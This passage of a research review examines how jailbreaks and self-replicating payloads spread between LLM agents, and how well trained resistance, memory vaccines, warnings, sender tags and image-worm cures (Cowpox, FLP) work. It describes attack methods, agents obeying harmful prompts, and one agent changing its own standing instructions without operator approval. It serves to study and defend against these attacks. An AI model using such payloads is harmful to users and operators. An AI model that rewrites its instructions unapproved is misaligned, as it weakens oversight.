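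This study comes closer to measuring spread because it reports a "contagion rate", the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. It also reports the attack success rate, which here counts harmful final answers. The researchers tested teams of three agents arranged in a chain, in a small hierarchy, and with every agent connected to every other. One attack gave an agent malicious traits, another inserted jailbreaks into messages between agents, and a third altered the user's instructions.

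The table gives results for fully connected teams running Qwen2.5-7B. AIME contains maths problems, GPQA science questions and LiveCodeBench programming tasks.

| Attack | Harmful final answers, before → after | Unsafe agents, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious traits | 33.7% → 0% | 43.1% → 2.6% |
| Altered messages, AIME | 33.3% → 3.3% | 67.8% → 45.2% |
| Altered messages, GPQA | 31.3% → 7.1% | 43.7% → 29.5% |
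| Altered messages, LiveCodeBench | 25.1% → 1.1% | 39.3% → 6.6% |
| Altered instructions, AIME | 28.3% → 6.7% | 48.8% → 36.1% |
| Altered instructions, GPQA | 29.3% → 11.1% | 49.0% → 28.5% |
| Altered instructions, LiveCodeBench | 34.9% → 14.9% | 60.9% → 40.5% |

In most rows of the paper's table, training reduced harmful answers by a much larger proportion than unsafe agents. The trained teams often caught the problem before the final answer, but only after some of their members had misbehaved. The paper's text puts contagion below 35% in every setting, which is inconsistent with the table. Chains did better, and with altered messages on AIME, their share of unsafe agents fell from 15% to 1.1%.

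The difference matters because an unsafe agent can infect others even if the team's final answer is harmless. On AIME with altered messages, harmful answers fell by 90% and unsafe agents by 33%. If the efficacy e in the earlier threshold formula were 90%, protecting every agent would stop outbreaks with an R0 of up to 10. If it were 33%, the limit would be only 1.5. These limits are only illustrative. Agents in a connected team are exposed repeatedly, so the risk per exposure may have fallen by more than 33%. The contagion rate also doesn't distinguish agents that caught the behaviour from a teammate from those that were attacked directly.

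This joint training lowered the attack success rate against the agent with malicious traits by 12 points more than training each defender alone did. The researchers attribute the difference to collaboration between the defenders. But agents trained alone would also have seen fewer messages from a compromised colleague, which could explain the difference without any collaboration.

Adding a guard sometimes matched or outperformed training. In the chain with a malicious agent, an untrained inspector that read all the messages kept the share of unsafe agents at 2.7%, compared with 19.1% for the trained team. With altered messages on AIME in the fully connected team, the two defences performed about equally.

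Training agents to work together can also weaken their refusals. In *latent communication*, agents pass one another internal numerical states instead of text. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trained only the links that carry these states, using harmless maths problems. A two-agent system complied with harmful requests at an average rate of 31.1% after supervised training and 7.9% after reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains a team therefore has to recheck how it handles harmful requests, even if the training data contain none.

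### The missing experiment

AdvEvo-MARL comes closest to measuring spread with and without training, but its attacks don't copy themselves. Literature searches have found no study that fine-tunes agents against self-replicating prompts and measures infection over several hops. Wu and colleagues also list comparisons before and after training, and tests over several hops, as future work.

Much of what researchers need to study this question already exists. They could run the memory-wipe chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues with an ordinary model and with the same model after SecPO training. They would have to adapt the payloads to the trained model. They would also have to include ordinary teamwork in the same runs to check whether the trained agents still accept useful instructions from one another.

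### Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, studied the cost of training a model only to resist. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, which produced a tree of conversations. The score of a reply y was

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

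where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that follow it. A reply could therefore score well by leading the conversation to the right answer later. The researchers compared alternative replies at the same point and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. One version trained only on examples of resisting a wrong answer, another only on examples of accepting a right one, and a third on an equal mix.

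In a test where an adversary argued for false claims, Llama-3.1-70B adopted them 61% of the time before training, 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training. However, resist-only training also made models reject correct advice. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%.

Resist-only training was also unstable. The researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model trivia questions and then challenged its answers. The resist-only model hardly changed its answers, but its accuracy before the challenge averaged only 44% over three training runs, compared with 73% for the original model. The balanced model scored 73% both before and after the challenge, while the original dropped to 40% after it.

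Balanced training also helped teams of models. When the original 70-billion-parameter model worked with an 8-billion-parameter one, the team's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model went first. Balanced training largely removed this gap and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

These are 2024 models, and the lesson may not carry over to payloads. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced models compared the plausibility of their own answer with that of the proposed one and switched when the other seemed more likely. This works for trivia, where the more plausible answer is usually right, but an instruction to delete files can be plausible and still be unauthorized. To balance resistance to payloads in the same way, developers would need pairs of equally plausible requests from other agents, only one of which serves the user's task.

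### One trained agent among untrained ones

A trained agent might also change how the untrained agents it interacts with behave. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this alignment propagation in *You Only Align Once*. An abstract of the work also appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Alignment Propagation*.

The researchers used a game in which two teams of five agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each loses 3. If only one cooperates, it loses 6 and the other gains 6. Before each choice, the agents on a team argue in turn and then vote. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model and placed this "seed" agent among four copies that had not been fine-tuned.

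In scenarios absent from the training data, the seed raised the team's rate of cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. The rate was 38% when the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, so most of the effect came from its arguments. With a seed fine-tuned on general reasoning instead of cooperation, the rate was 41%, so some of the increase may not have come from cooperative training.

After teams with three seeds reached full cooperation, the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents. Cooperation fell to 82.5%, still far above the level of teams that had never had a seed. But the agents could still see the outcome of the previous round, so they may have kept cooperating because it had worked, without having accepted the argument for it.

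Spread was much weaker when agents met in pairs. The paper's headline result comes from a simulation of 100 agents that trade to survive, in which 91.5% of trades succeeded with trained agents and 21.6% with untrained ones. This comparison does not measure spread, because every agent in the first population was trained. In mixed populations, trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained seeds and 38.2% when half the agents were seeds. The effect grew late in the runs, but only with many seeds. The seeds also had an altruistic profile, so their behaviour was not due to training alone.

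The same method can spread bad behaviour. The researchers trained a seed agent to argue for defection and placed it among untrained Llama-3.1-8B agents, whose cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%. Cooperation may also fall without a hostile seed. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models playing social dilemma games tended to become less cooperative over time, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

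None of these studies tested whether a trained agent can make its colleagues resist jailbreaks. The game also rewards cooperation and gives the seed an audience of four every round, both of which favour persuasion. The seed works because its colleagues can be persuaded, so training all of them to resist one another's arguments would probably weaken the seed as well as the payload.

### When there is nothing to refuse

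All the training methods so far assume that the planted text asks for something. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies a bias that spreads without any mention of its subject. It uses subliminal prompting, in which unrelated text shifts a model's preferences. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B agent instructed to love the number 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

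The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to spread its enthusiasm. Each agent then wrote a message to the next. The researchers discarded the under 1% of conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 66 times as often as agents did in conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent named it 6 times as often. This comparison matters because conversations about random numbers also made some answers considerably more common. The effect usually weakened along the chain, and at the sixth agent it was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

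The harm measured in *Thought Virus* was small. In a chain of three agents, the paper compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful, using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The third agent's average accuracy was 74.2% with the first kind and 73.8% with the second. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The version listed by the machine learning conference ICML 2026 replaced "viral misalignment" in the title with "subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

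Even so, this attack is a difficult case for trained resistance because no message asks for anything harmful. A model that checks whether each action serves the user's task would find nothing wrong with another agent's preference for the number 613. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the attack would evade both message filters and paraphrasing, though they did not test it against either defence. A filter might detect a sudden rise in mentions of one number, but there would be no obvious reason to block them.

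Distillation from the clean context, in which the teacher reads the conversation without the talk about the number, might help because it doesn't require the model to recognise an instruction. Nobody seems to have tried it. Developers would have to know which harmless-looking text to remove, and the numbers in the experiment were found by testing all 1,000 three-digit numbers on one model. The links between numbers and animals also differ from model to model. In a mixed network, an agent running a different model could pass on its enthusiasm for 613 without becoming any fonder of lions, and a test of its own preferences would not show that it was spreading the bias.

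## What do vaccines and warnings placed in an agent's context achieve?

A few sentences in an agent's context can sharply reduce the spread of a payload, at least in the attacks researchers have tried. A warning describes what the agent should look out for, while a memory vaccine shows the agent handling a malicious message safely.

### An invented memory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested memory vaccines on a simulated team of laboratory agents. Each agent's history listed the messages it had received, along with its reasoning and actions in response. The researchers invented an entry in the same format and made it the agent's first memory.

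In one such entry, the laboratory's manager orders the agent to have a robot send the microscopes to an outside address. The agent reasons that the order does not fit its mission and that someone may have hijacked the manager. It then tells a colleague that it has received a harmful message and asks for reports of anything unusual. This is an active vaccine, because the agent refuses and also alerts others. In a passive vaccine the agent only refuses, as when a human orders it to flood the laboratory to test the drains and it treats the message as spam and does nothing.

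A vaccine is a single worked example that shows the model a record of itself refusing a suspicious order, without stating a rule. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so a model that reads this record should be more likely to refuse the next suspicious order. In RogueHandoff-20, agents often continued harmful work that appeared in their history as their own, and vaccines probably use the same tendency to encourage refusal.

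Peigné and colleagues compared the vaccines with safety instructions in the system prompt, which also came in two versions. The passive version told the agent to watch for jailbreak attempts and examine requests carefully. The active version also told it to alert other AI systems and share what it had noticed. Neither the instructions nor the vaccines mentioned the kind of attack the researchers then used.

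### Seven agents in a laboratory

The team had seven agents with different jobs, including a manager called Atlas and a technician called Deng that operated the laboratory robot. The agents began an ordinary research task, and after they had processed two messages, Peigné and colleagues sent a malicious prompt to one of the other five. The prompt asked for a reaction that would blow up the laboratory and for the agent to tell the rest of the team. The researchers excluded Atlas as the first recipient because its authority would have helped the attack, and Deng because it would probably have obeyed without telling anyone.

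They used 12 malicious prompts three times each, giving 36 runs for every combination of model and defence. All seven agents in a run had the same defence. A run ended when an agent ordered the robot to carry out the reaction, or when the agents stopped exchanging messages or reached a message limit. The table shows robustness, the share of runs without an explosion, for five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

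| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 94.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 77.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 86.1% |
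| Average | 76.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 90.0% |

Active vaccines cut the number of explosions from 42 in 180 runs to 18, a clear improvement. With active instructions there were 22 explosions, and the gap of 2.2 percentage points between the two defences is smaller than its standard error of about 3.3 points. The table therefore does not support Peigné and colleagues' conclusion that active vaccines are the most reliable of the four defences.

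The ranking also depends on one model, GPT-4o mini, which did far better with the active vaccine than with the passive one. Without GPT-4o mini, the four defences are almost level, with passive vaccines and passive instructions both averaging 91.7%, active vaccines 91.0% and active instructions 89.6%. The overall benefit of passive vaccines, 12 fewer explosions than with no defence, could be due to chance. The researchers did not run significance tests, and the usual standard errors treat all 36 runs as independent although they come from only 12 prompts.

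GPT-3.5 became less robust under three of the four defences. It caused five explosions with no defence, ten with passive instructions, 12 with active instructions and seven with the active vaccine. These numbers are small, and even the rise from five to 12 could be chance. If that rise is real, it may be because several of the malicious prompts were written as urgent safety notices for the whole team, and a weak model told to alert its colleagues to danger might pass them on. But this would not explain why passive instructions also seemed to increase the number of explosions.

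### Explosions and infections

Robustness measures whether the agents avoid starting the reaction before the message limit, not how many of them are infected. A run can count as robust even if six agents adopt the payload, and two infected agents are enough for a failure if one of them is Deng. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo were equally robust with no defence, but GPT-3.5's robustness may have been partly due to incompetence, as in Lee and Tiwari's tests. The 57% fall in explosions with active vaccines therefore can't be used as the efficacy e in the threshold formula.

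Peigné and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the agents' behaviour on a five-step scale. The scale runs from resisting the malicious instruction and getting others to resist, to following it and getting others to comply, which comes close to being infected in the strict sense. They report that the defences reduced the number of compromised messages, by up to 2.8 for GPT-4 Turbo with passive instructions. This measure is better evidence about spread than the explosions are, but it counts messages instead of agents. Estimating the susceptibility q would also require the number of clean agents that read each message.

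In one published run with no defence, the instruction spread from the first victim through two other agents, one of them Atlas, to Deng, and Deng caused the explosion. Each agent reworded the instruction, so the defences had to handle many more variants than the original 12 prompts.

In one run with active vaccines, an agent called Edison adopted the payload and wrote to Atlas. Atlas did not obey, but sent a colleague a notice about a reported emergency. The colleague then sent a shorter version to Edison, the only agent already compromised. Both notices contained the phrase "report any unusual activity immediately", which also appears in the vaccine. The vaccine's example alert is also addressed to Edison, so the agents may have copied its wording and recipient as well as its caution. Operators who write such vaccines should probably have the agent in the example alert someone who can't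 be infected, such as a human.

Alerts should be most useful when only some agents are vaccinated, because those agents could warn the others. Peigné and colleagues gave every agent in a run the same defence, so they didn't test whether this works.

### The cost in cooperation

Peigné and colleagues measured how much the defences reduced agents' willingness to cooperate. They took the histories of 30 agents from runs with no defence, with seven messages in each history. They then added one of the defences and sent the agent one of six harmless but unusual requests. The table shows how often the agents accepted.

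| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
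| Published average | 87.1% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

According to the study's abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration. In the table, only the instructions reduce it, and the vaccines leave acceptance almost unchanged for every model. The researchers acknowledge this in their discussion, but they also write that active resistance usually reduces cooperation. Active vaccines did not measurably reduce it, and active instructions reduced it less on average than passive ones. The effect on cooperation seems to depend on whether the defence is an instruction or an example.

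Vaccines' effect on an agent's willingness to accept unusual requests is a better argument for them than their robustness. The August version of GPT-4o had no explosions with either kind of instruction or with the passive vaccine. It accepted 91.7% of the unusual requests with the vaccine, the same as with no defence, but only 26.1% or 16.7% with the instructions, depending on the kind.

The published averages do not quite match the rows above them in the table. For example, the five models average 53.5% for passive instructions, but the table gives 52.3%. In the AAAI conference version, Peigné and colleagues mention six models, and their total of 5,400 trials also requires six. The averages therefore probably include a sixth model that is missing from the table. Leaving it out changes no average by more than about a percentage point.

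A more serious problem is that all six requests concerned toxic or otherwise dangerous substances (one example is the effect of industrial solvents on aquatic life), while the agents' own project was about growing crystals. The test therefore measures whether agents turn down work that sounds dangerous. Instructions to watch for jailbreaks may reduce acceptance much less for routine requests, which make up most of a team's messages. The researchers call acceptance an imperfect proxy for collaboration and suggest measuring what the whole team achieves.

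The comparison may also have favoured the vaccines. In the laboratory runs, the attack came so early that the vaccine was almost the only thing in the target's history. In the cooperation test, the history also held seven ordinary messages. If the vaccine came before those messages, they may have weakened its effect before the unusual request arrived. Instructions in the system prompt would be less affected. A fairer test would send the malicious prompt and the unusual request to copies of the same agent at the same point in its history.

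Peigné and colleagues also used the same 12 prewritten malicious prompts against every defence, and they describe their attacks as simple. They did not try to write a prompt that would get past a vaccinated agent, so the 90% is comparable with the fixed-template results for Meta-SecAlign, which looked good until researchers tried adaptive attacks.

### A warning about requests to pass something on

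In 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning in the form of a short paragraph at the end of the default SOUL.md, the file that feeds the system prompt. In it, they tell the agent that some agents have picked up ideas or goals that spread themselves, and ask it to recognise these and help stop them. They also tell it not to comply if another agent asks it to do something and to pass the request on. The researchers used the first version that a language model generated and did not tune it.

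This warning paragraph stopped the four action payloads in the memory-wipe chains. Without it, the original carrier infected 61% of the agents it reached. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the protection "near-total" in one place and total in another, and the difference matters in a network with a high fan-out. Most of their experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their wider comparison of models omitted the warning, so it gives little evidence of how well the warning would protect other susceptible models, such as GPT-5.4.

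In many meetings, the warned agent also cured its partner by persuading it to rewrite its SOUL.md. The warning may therefore reduce fan-out as well as susceptibility, because a carrier that meets a warned agent can stop being a carrier. One cured agent wrote in its SOUL.md that another agent had caught a self-replicating protocol in the file. It also added rules for itself, such as consulting other agents when unsure and assuming that its own files could be compromised. But it also resolved to prefer scepticism to efficiency, a change to its standing instructions that no operator had approved.

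The warning seems to have worked better than the instructions in the laboratory study, although the two experiments used different models and measured different things. One likely reason is that the warning is more specific. An agent instructed to watch for jailbreaks has to guess what one looks like, and may mistake a request about toxic solvents for one. A request to pass something on is easier to recognise, and all 12 of the laboratory prompts contained one. None of the six harmless requests did, so this kind of warning might also reduce cooperation less.

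That is only a guess, because neither the main results on the warning nor the attacks on it described below include a measure of ordinary teamwork. Some legitimate messages would fail the warning's test. In the office example, the coordinator might ask one coding agent to switch to a new file format and tell the other to do the same. In one published exchange, a warned agent told its partner that it had flagged the partner's first message as a possible attack, and apologised in case the message had been a genuine test of the system. Researchers would have to mix legitimate requests like the coordinator's with the payloads to find out how often false alarms happen.

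### Attacks on the warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the warning against attacks developed to beat it. They repeated their automated search for all four action payloads, this time with warned agents as targets. The model that wrote the payloads could read the failed conversations, so it could tailor new payloads to the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop.

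Most of the payloads failed to convince even the first agent. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on. This ends the outbreak but would not undo an action such as deleting files. One version of the cryptocurrency advertisement infected a warned agent about 5% of the time. Its wording about passing itself on was much subtler than that of the other payloads.

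The researchers argue that attackers face a dilemma. In their experiments, a payload without a clear and central instruction to spread soon died out because carriers stopped mentioning it, but the warning describes that kind of instruction. The researchers add that small changes to the warning would probably defeat any attack that got through.

This argument is persuasive for payloads that spread through instructions to copy them, but payloads can also spread in other ways. In Morris II, the mail database stored the payload whether or not the assistant understood it. In *Thought Virus*, an enthusiasm for particular numbers spread, at least after the first agent, without any request that the warning would catch. Defenders also have to wait until someone notices a new payload before they can adjust the warning, and by then it may have reached many agents.

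The search was also fairly weak. It ran only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was harder to infect than Gemini 3 Flash in the earlier experiments, so nobody knows whether warned Gemini agents would have been as resistant. The researchers also say that a payload based on a jailbreak might persuade a model to ignore its system prompt. The standard search tried each payload only three times on a two-hop chain. A payload that infects 10% of warned agents would have a 73% chance of failing to infect the first agent in all three attempts, and the search would then probably discard it. With a fan-out of 10, a 10% infection rate is just enough for R to reach 1.

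The same search also failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no warning and an almost empty SOUL.md. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that Sonnet behaves as though it always had the warning in its system prompt. This suggests that training can produce similar protection, but they did not study how Sonnet acquired it.

### Losing the protection

A defence in the context works only while the agent can read it. A warning in SOUL.md survives a context reset, but a vaccine in the agent's history is lost unless the operator inserts it again at the start of each session. Many systems also summarise or drop the oldest parts of the history during a long session to save space, and the vaccine is the oldest entry. Peigné and colleagues tested short runs without resets, so their results don't show whether protection fades.

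Some of the payloads for spreading ideologies contained instructions to replace all of SOUL.md, so an agent that complied would lose the warning as it became infected. The script in the hybrid attack would have the same effect once an agent ran it. Operators can avoid this by keeping the warning in a part of the system prompt that the agent can't edit.

Another weakness of vaccines is that they rely on the model following examples in its own history. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory could plant the opposite example, in which the agent receives a strange order, carries it out and passes it on without harm. A model that has learned to give stored memories little weight would be less vulnerable, but it might also ignore the vaccine. Peigné and colleagues did not test either case.

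### Naming the sender

In the system that Lee and Tiwari attacked in 2024, agents could not always tell whether text came from the user or from another agent. Their defence, LLM Tagging, puts an agent's name in front of every message that agent passes on. They combined it with several existing defences that also need no access to the model's weights, and measured how often the attack on the agents succeeded with OpenAI's GPT models.

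| Defence | Attack success alone | With LLM Tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Marking: a special symbol sets agents' text apart from the user's | 76% | 0% |
| Instruction defence: an order never to modify the user's instructions | – | 3% |
| Sandwich: the user's instructions surround the other agents' responses | nearly all | 16% |

LLM Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Lee and Tiwari were not surprised, because ordinary prompt injections often work even when the model knows that the text comes from an email. A model can know where text comes from without knowing how to treat it. The other defences tell the model to protect the user's instructions, which is of limited use if it can't identify them. This may be why combining the defences worked so much better than using them separately. Fine-tuning methods such as SecPO also depend on both a label and a rule for handling it.

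Marking stopped every attack at first, but the attack success rate rose to 76% after the researchers wrote a counterattack that neutralised the symbol. They do not report a similar effort against marking and tagging together, so the 0% rate for that combination may also rise under a targeted attack. They wrote all their attacks by hand and cite other research in which automatically generated prompts got past similar defences.

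A tag also gives little protection when the named sender is a trusted colleague. In the laboratory, agents already knew which colleague had written to them, and some still passed the malicious instruction along until it reached Deng. Knowing the sender would have helped them only if they also had a reason to doubt the request.

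## Can a cure spread through the network by itself?

In a simulated network of agents that exchange images, a cure made by 3% of the agents spread and almost ended an outbreak. By then, about nine in ten agents had caught the malicious image. Nobody seems to have shown the same in a network that exchanges text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, designed this cure against Agent Smith, the image attack described earlier. (They are a different team from the one that built RogueHandoff-20.) They assume the defender controls only a few agents and can't change the rest, for instance because the agents run on their owners' phones.

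### How the cure works

Before an agent in this system asks a question, it searches its album for the image that best matches its recent chats. The attacker has adjusted the malicious image's pixels so that the search selects it. Each harmful exchange also goes into the agents' chat histories, which makes the image an even better match next time.

The defending agents chat like all the others. When one of them receives the malicious image, it gives a harmful answer too, but then asks a language model whether that answer was harmful. If so, it makes a cure sample, an image that scores slightly higher in the search than the malicious one but produces normal conversation. It replaces the malicious image in its album with the cure and sends the cure to partners in ordinary chats. An infected partner saves the cure, retrieves it at the next search and passes it on instead of the malicious image.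 Clean agents save it too, and it protects them as long as it stays in their albums.

There are two ways to make the cure. Let R(x, μ′) be the search score of image x when the chat history contains the harmful text μ′. The first method starts from the malicious image x_v and looks for the change in pixels, φ, that maximises

R(x_v + φ, μ′)

Nothing in this formula removes the harmful effect, but Wu and colleagues found that raising the score usually destroyed it anyway. The second method starts from a harmless image x_b and maximises

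R(x_b + φ, μ′) + R(x_b + φ, C)

where C is a description of the harmless image. The second term keeps the image useful in ordinary searches.

This optimisation changes only pixels and leaves every agent's weights fixed, so an agent loses its protection once the cure drops out of its album. The defender needs access to the retrieval model, which compares images with text, and the cure helps other agents only if their retrieval models also rank it above the malicious image. In a population with two chat models and two retrieval models, Wu and colleagues found that the attack was weaker and the cure was almost as effective as before.

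The check for harmful answers doesn't need to be very accurate, because a defending agent usually encounters the malicious image several times and needs to catch it only once. In a single pass, the check classified 84.7% of test outputs correctly, missed harmful ones in 12.5% of cases and raised false alarms in 2.8%. The paper calls the last two figures error rates, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all outputs. If so, the check missed more than 12.5% of the harmful outputs.

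### The recovery theorem

Let i be the share of infected agents and h the share that hold the cure. When an infected agent questions a clean one, it infects it with probability β. A cured agent converts a partner with probability ε, and an infected agent reinfects a cured partner with probability η. With random pairing, as in Agent Smith's equation, this gives

di/dt = ½[βi(1 − i − h) + ηih − εih]

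dh/dt = ½[εh(1 − h) − ηih]

The theorem says that the infection disappears if ε > η, meaning that the cure displaces the malicious image more readily than the reverse. The proof is short. The second equation is the same as

dh/dt = ½h[ε(1 − h) − ηi]

Since i can't exceed 1 − h, the bracket is at least (ε − η)(1 − h), which is positive until every agent has the cure. The infection probability β does not matter, so even a malicious image that infects every clean agent it reaches will eventually disappear. The paper also mistakenly states the condition as ε ≥ η. If the two are equal, the first equation reduces to ½βi(1 − i − h), which is never negative, so the infected share never falls.

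The theorem also assumes a very large population in which agents never lose either image and the cure converts clean and infected agents equally easily. In the simulations, albums hold ten images, so agents lose the cure and the malicious image can infect them again.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long recovery takes or how much harm happens first. If every agent is either infected or cured, the cure takes about 14/(ε − η) rounds to go from 3% to 97% of agents. That is 14 rounds if the cure always wins, but 140 if ε exceeds η by only 0.1. The malicious image also starts spreading before the cure, because the defenders can't make a cure until they receive that image. In a population of 128 with four defenders, about 25 agents would have the image before the first defender received it, if agents caught it in random order.

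### Four defenders among 128 agents

Wu and colleagues simulated 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5-7B for 64 rounds, with four defenders. They tried four versions of the attack, two that changed pixels in a border around the image and two that changed pixels throughout. The table gives the range across these versions.

| Measure | No defence | Cure from the malicious image | Cure from a harmless image |
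|---|---|---|---|
| Infected at some point by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–91% | 84–92% |
| Infected at the peak | 99–100% | 55–76% | 55–78% |
| Infected at round 50 | 94–99% | 2–3% | 0–3% |

An agent counted as infected in a round if it retrieved the malicious image and asked the harmful question, or gave the harmful answer. With the cure, the infected share fell below 10% by about round 40. The cure speeds up recovery but prevents few infections. This limit may be acceptable if infected agents only say offensive things. The cure would help little against a payload that deletes files, because an agent does the damage the first time it obeys.

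More defenders help because one of them encounters the malicious image sooner. The peak fell from about 100% with one defender to about 40% with 16 (one agent in eight). When the population grew to 512 but the number of defenders stayed at four, the peak came later and was higher.

The first method also restored much of the original image's meaning. Wu and colleagues made malicious versions of 200 ordinary images and then cured them. They used a standard measure of shared wording, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare agents' answers about the malicious and cured versions with the agents' answers about the originals. Answers scored about 0.01 at most for the malicious versions and 0.82 to 0.87 for the cured ones.

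### An attacker who uses the cure

The attacker can obtain the cure from any agent it controls. In one test, the attacker optimised the cure further until the new version outscored the original and was harmful again, then released it at round 65. The second outbreak had a much lower peak than the first, but the text gives no figure.

Wu and colleagues argue that defenders have a lasting advantage, because a cure only has to score well, while a malicious image must also cause harm. The best possible cure therefore scores at least as high as the best malicious image. But a tie would not satisfy ε > η. The attacker also moves first each time, so new images could keep causing outbreaks even if each one has a cure.

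The test also covered only the search score. An attacker could instead aim for harmful answers that the check does not recognise, and the defenders would then never make a cure. Wu and colleagues varied the check's wording to make this harder but did not report an attack on the check.

### Deleting the image instead

Ma, Yang and Zhang object in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) that a shared cure makes agents' responses alike and hides the infection without removing it. Their defence, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), runs separately on each agent and doesn't spread a cure between them.

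Before talking to anyone, the agent simulates conversations between several invented characters, four by default, using its own album. In a clean agent, different characters choose different images and say different things. In an infected agent, they keep choosing the malicious image and giving the same harmful answer. FLP measures the variety of images by their entropy,

E = −Σ P(I) log P(I)

where P(I) is the share of simulated searches that return image I. If every search returns the same image, E is zero. A second measure compares the meanings of the conversations. FLP treats the agent as infected only if both measures fall below thresholds taken from clean systems.

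FLP then looks for the malicious image. If the simulated conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, the infection is probably new, so FLP deletes the latest image and chat record. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half in the same way and keeps splitting any half that looks infected. Once a suspicious group has three images or fewer, FLP deletes the whole group.

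In a test on 800 agents, 70% of them infected, FLP detected 88% to 100% of the infected agents, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the clean ones. In a separate test, it removed 97.7% of malicious images and kept 80.6% of harmless ones. Agents therefore lose some of their memories, and could lose more if false alarms recur over a long run.

FLP's outbreak results look far better than Cowpox's, but FLP ran on every agent and Cowpox on only a few. In populations of 128 with four agents infected at the start, at most 5.47% of agents, or seven, were ever infected under FLP. When Ma and colleagues ran Cowpox on the same attacks, about 95% to 100% of agents caught the image at some point. FLP ran even on the agents that started with the malicious image, and in most settings it deleted all the planted images before the first conversation. In the threshold formula, this is full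 coverage against coverage of a few per cent, so the comparison does not show which defence is better when the defender controls only a few agents. FLP might do poorly there, because an agent that cleans itself does not help its neighbours.

The published infection figures for two models, InternVL2-8B and InstructBLIP-7B, are identical to the last digit both without a defence and with Cowpox, which suggests a copying error.

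### Does a shared cure make agents alike?

In their theoretical argument for this objection, Ma and colleagues assume much of what they are trying to prove. They assume that a cured agent retrieves almost nothing but the cure, which implies that variety collapses once every agent is cured.

Their measurements are better evidence. Over the whole 64 rounds, the variety of retrieved images under Cowpox was 41% to 60% of that in a system with no attack. Part of this loss comes from the outbreak itself, when infected agents all retrieve the malicious image. But if variety in the attack-free system stayed roughly constant, the published figures imply that variety under Cowpox was only about 30% to 63% of that level in the second half of the runs, when the infection was mostly over. So the cure itself seems to narrow what agents retrieve. Wu and colleagues also noticed that defending agents tend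 to choose only one or two cures, which can make conversations monotonous. They suggest making cures from a wider range of images.

The agents' answers remained about as varied under Cowpox as with no attack, however. Ma and colleagues measured how widely the conversations in each round were spread in meaning. At round 64, the average over their eight attack settings was 0.37 under Cowpox, compared with 0.38 with no attack. But the subject matter changed, and Cowpox moved it further from that of the attack-free system than FLP did. The agents seem to have talked about the same few images in different ways.

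At first, Cowpox only suppresses the infection, because a cured agent still has the malicious image in its album. But these albums discard the oldest image first, so an agent that catches the malicious image and later receives the cure will lose the malicious image before the cure, unless another agent sends it a new copy. Losing it takes about 20 rounds, because an agent gains an image in about half the rounds. In a memory that keeps everything, such as a mail archive, the malicious item would stay indefinitely and could return if the cure stopped ranking above it.

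Ma and colleagues also argue that an attacker could not easily adapt to FLP, because a malicious image spreads by making agents repeat themselves. They did not test this. FLP flags an agent only when both measures are low, so an attacker could avoid being flagged by keeping just one of them high, for example with an image that produces harmful answers on many different subjects.

### From images to text

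Cowpox depends on features that many text systems lack. Its agents retrieve one image at a time, so the cure displaces the malicious image. A mail assistant like the ones Morris II attacked may put 20 emails into its context at once, so a cure that ranked first would still appear next to the payload. Agents in Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns recalled three memories at a time, and keeping the payload out would take three harmless memories that outranked it.

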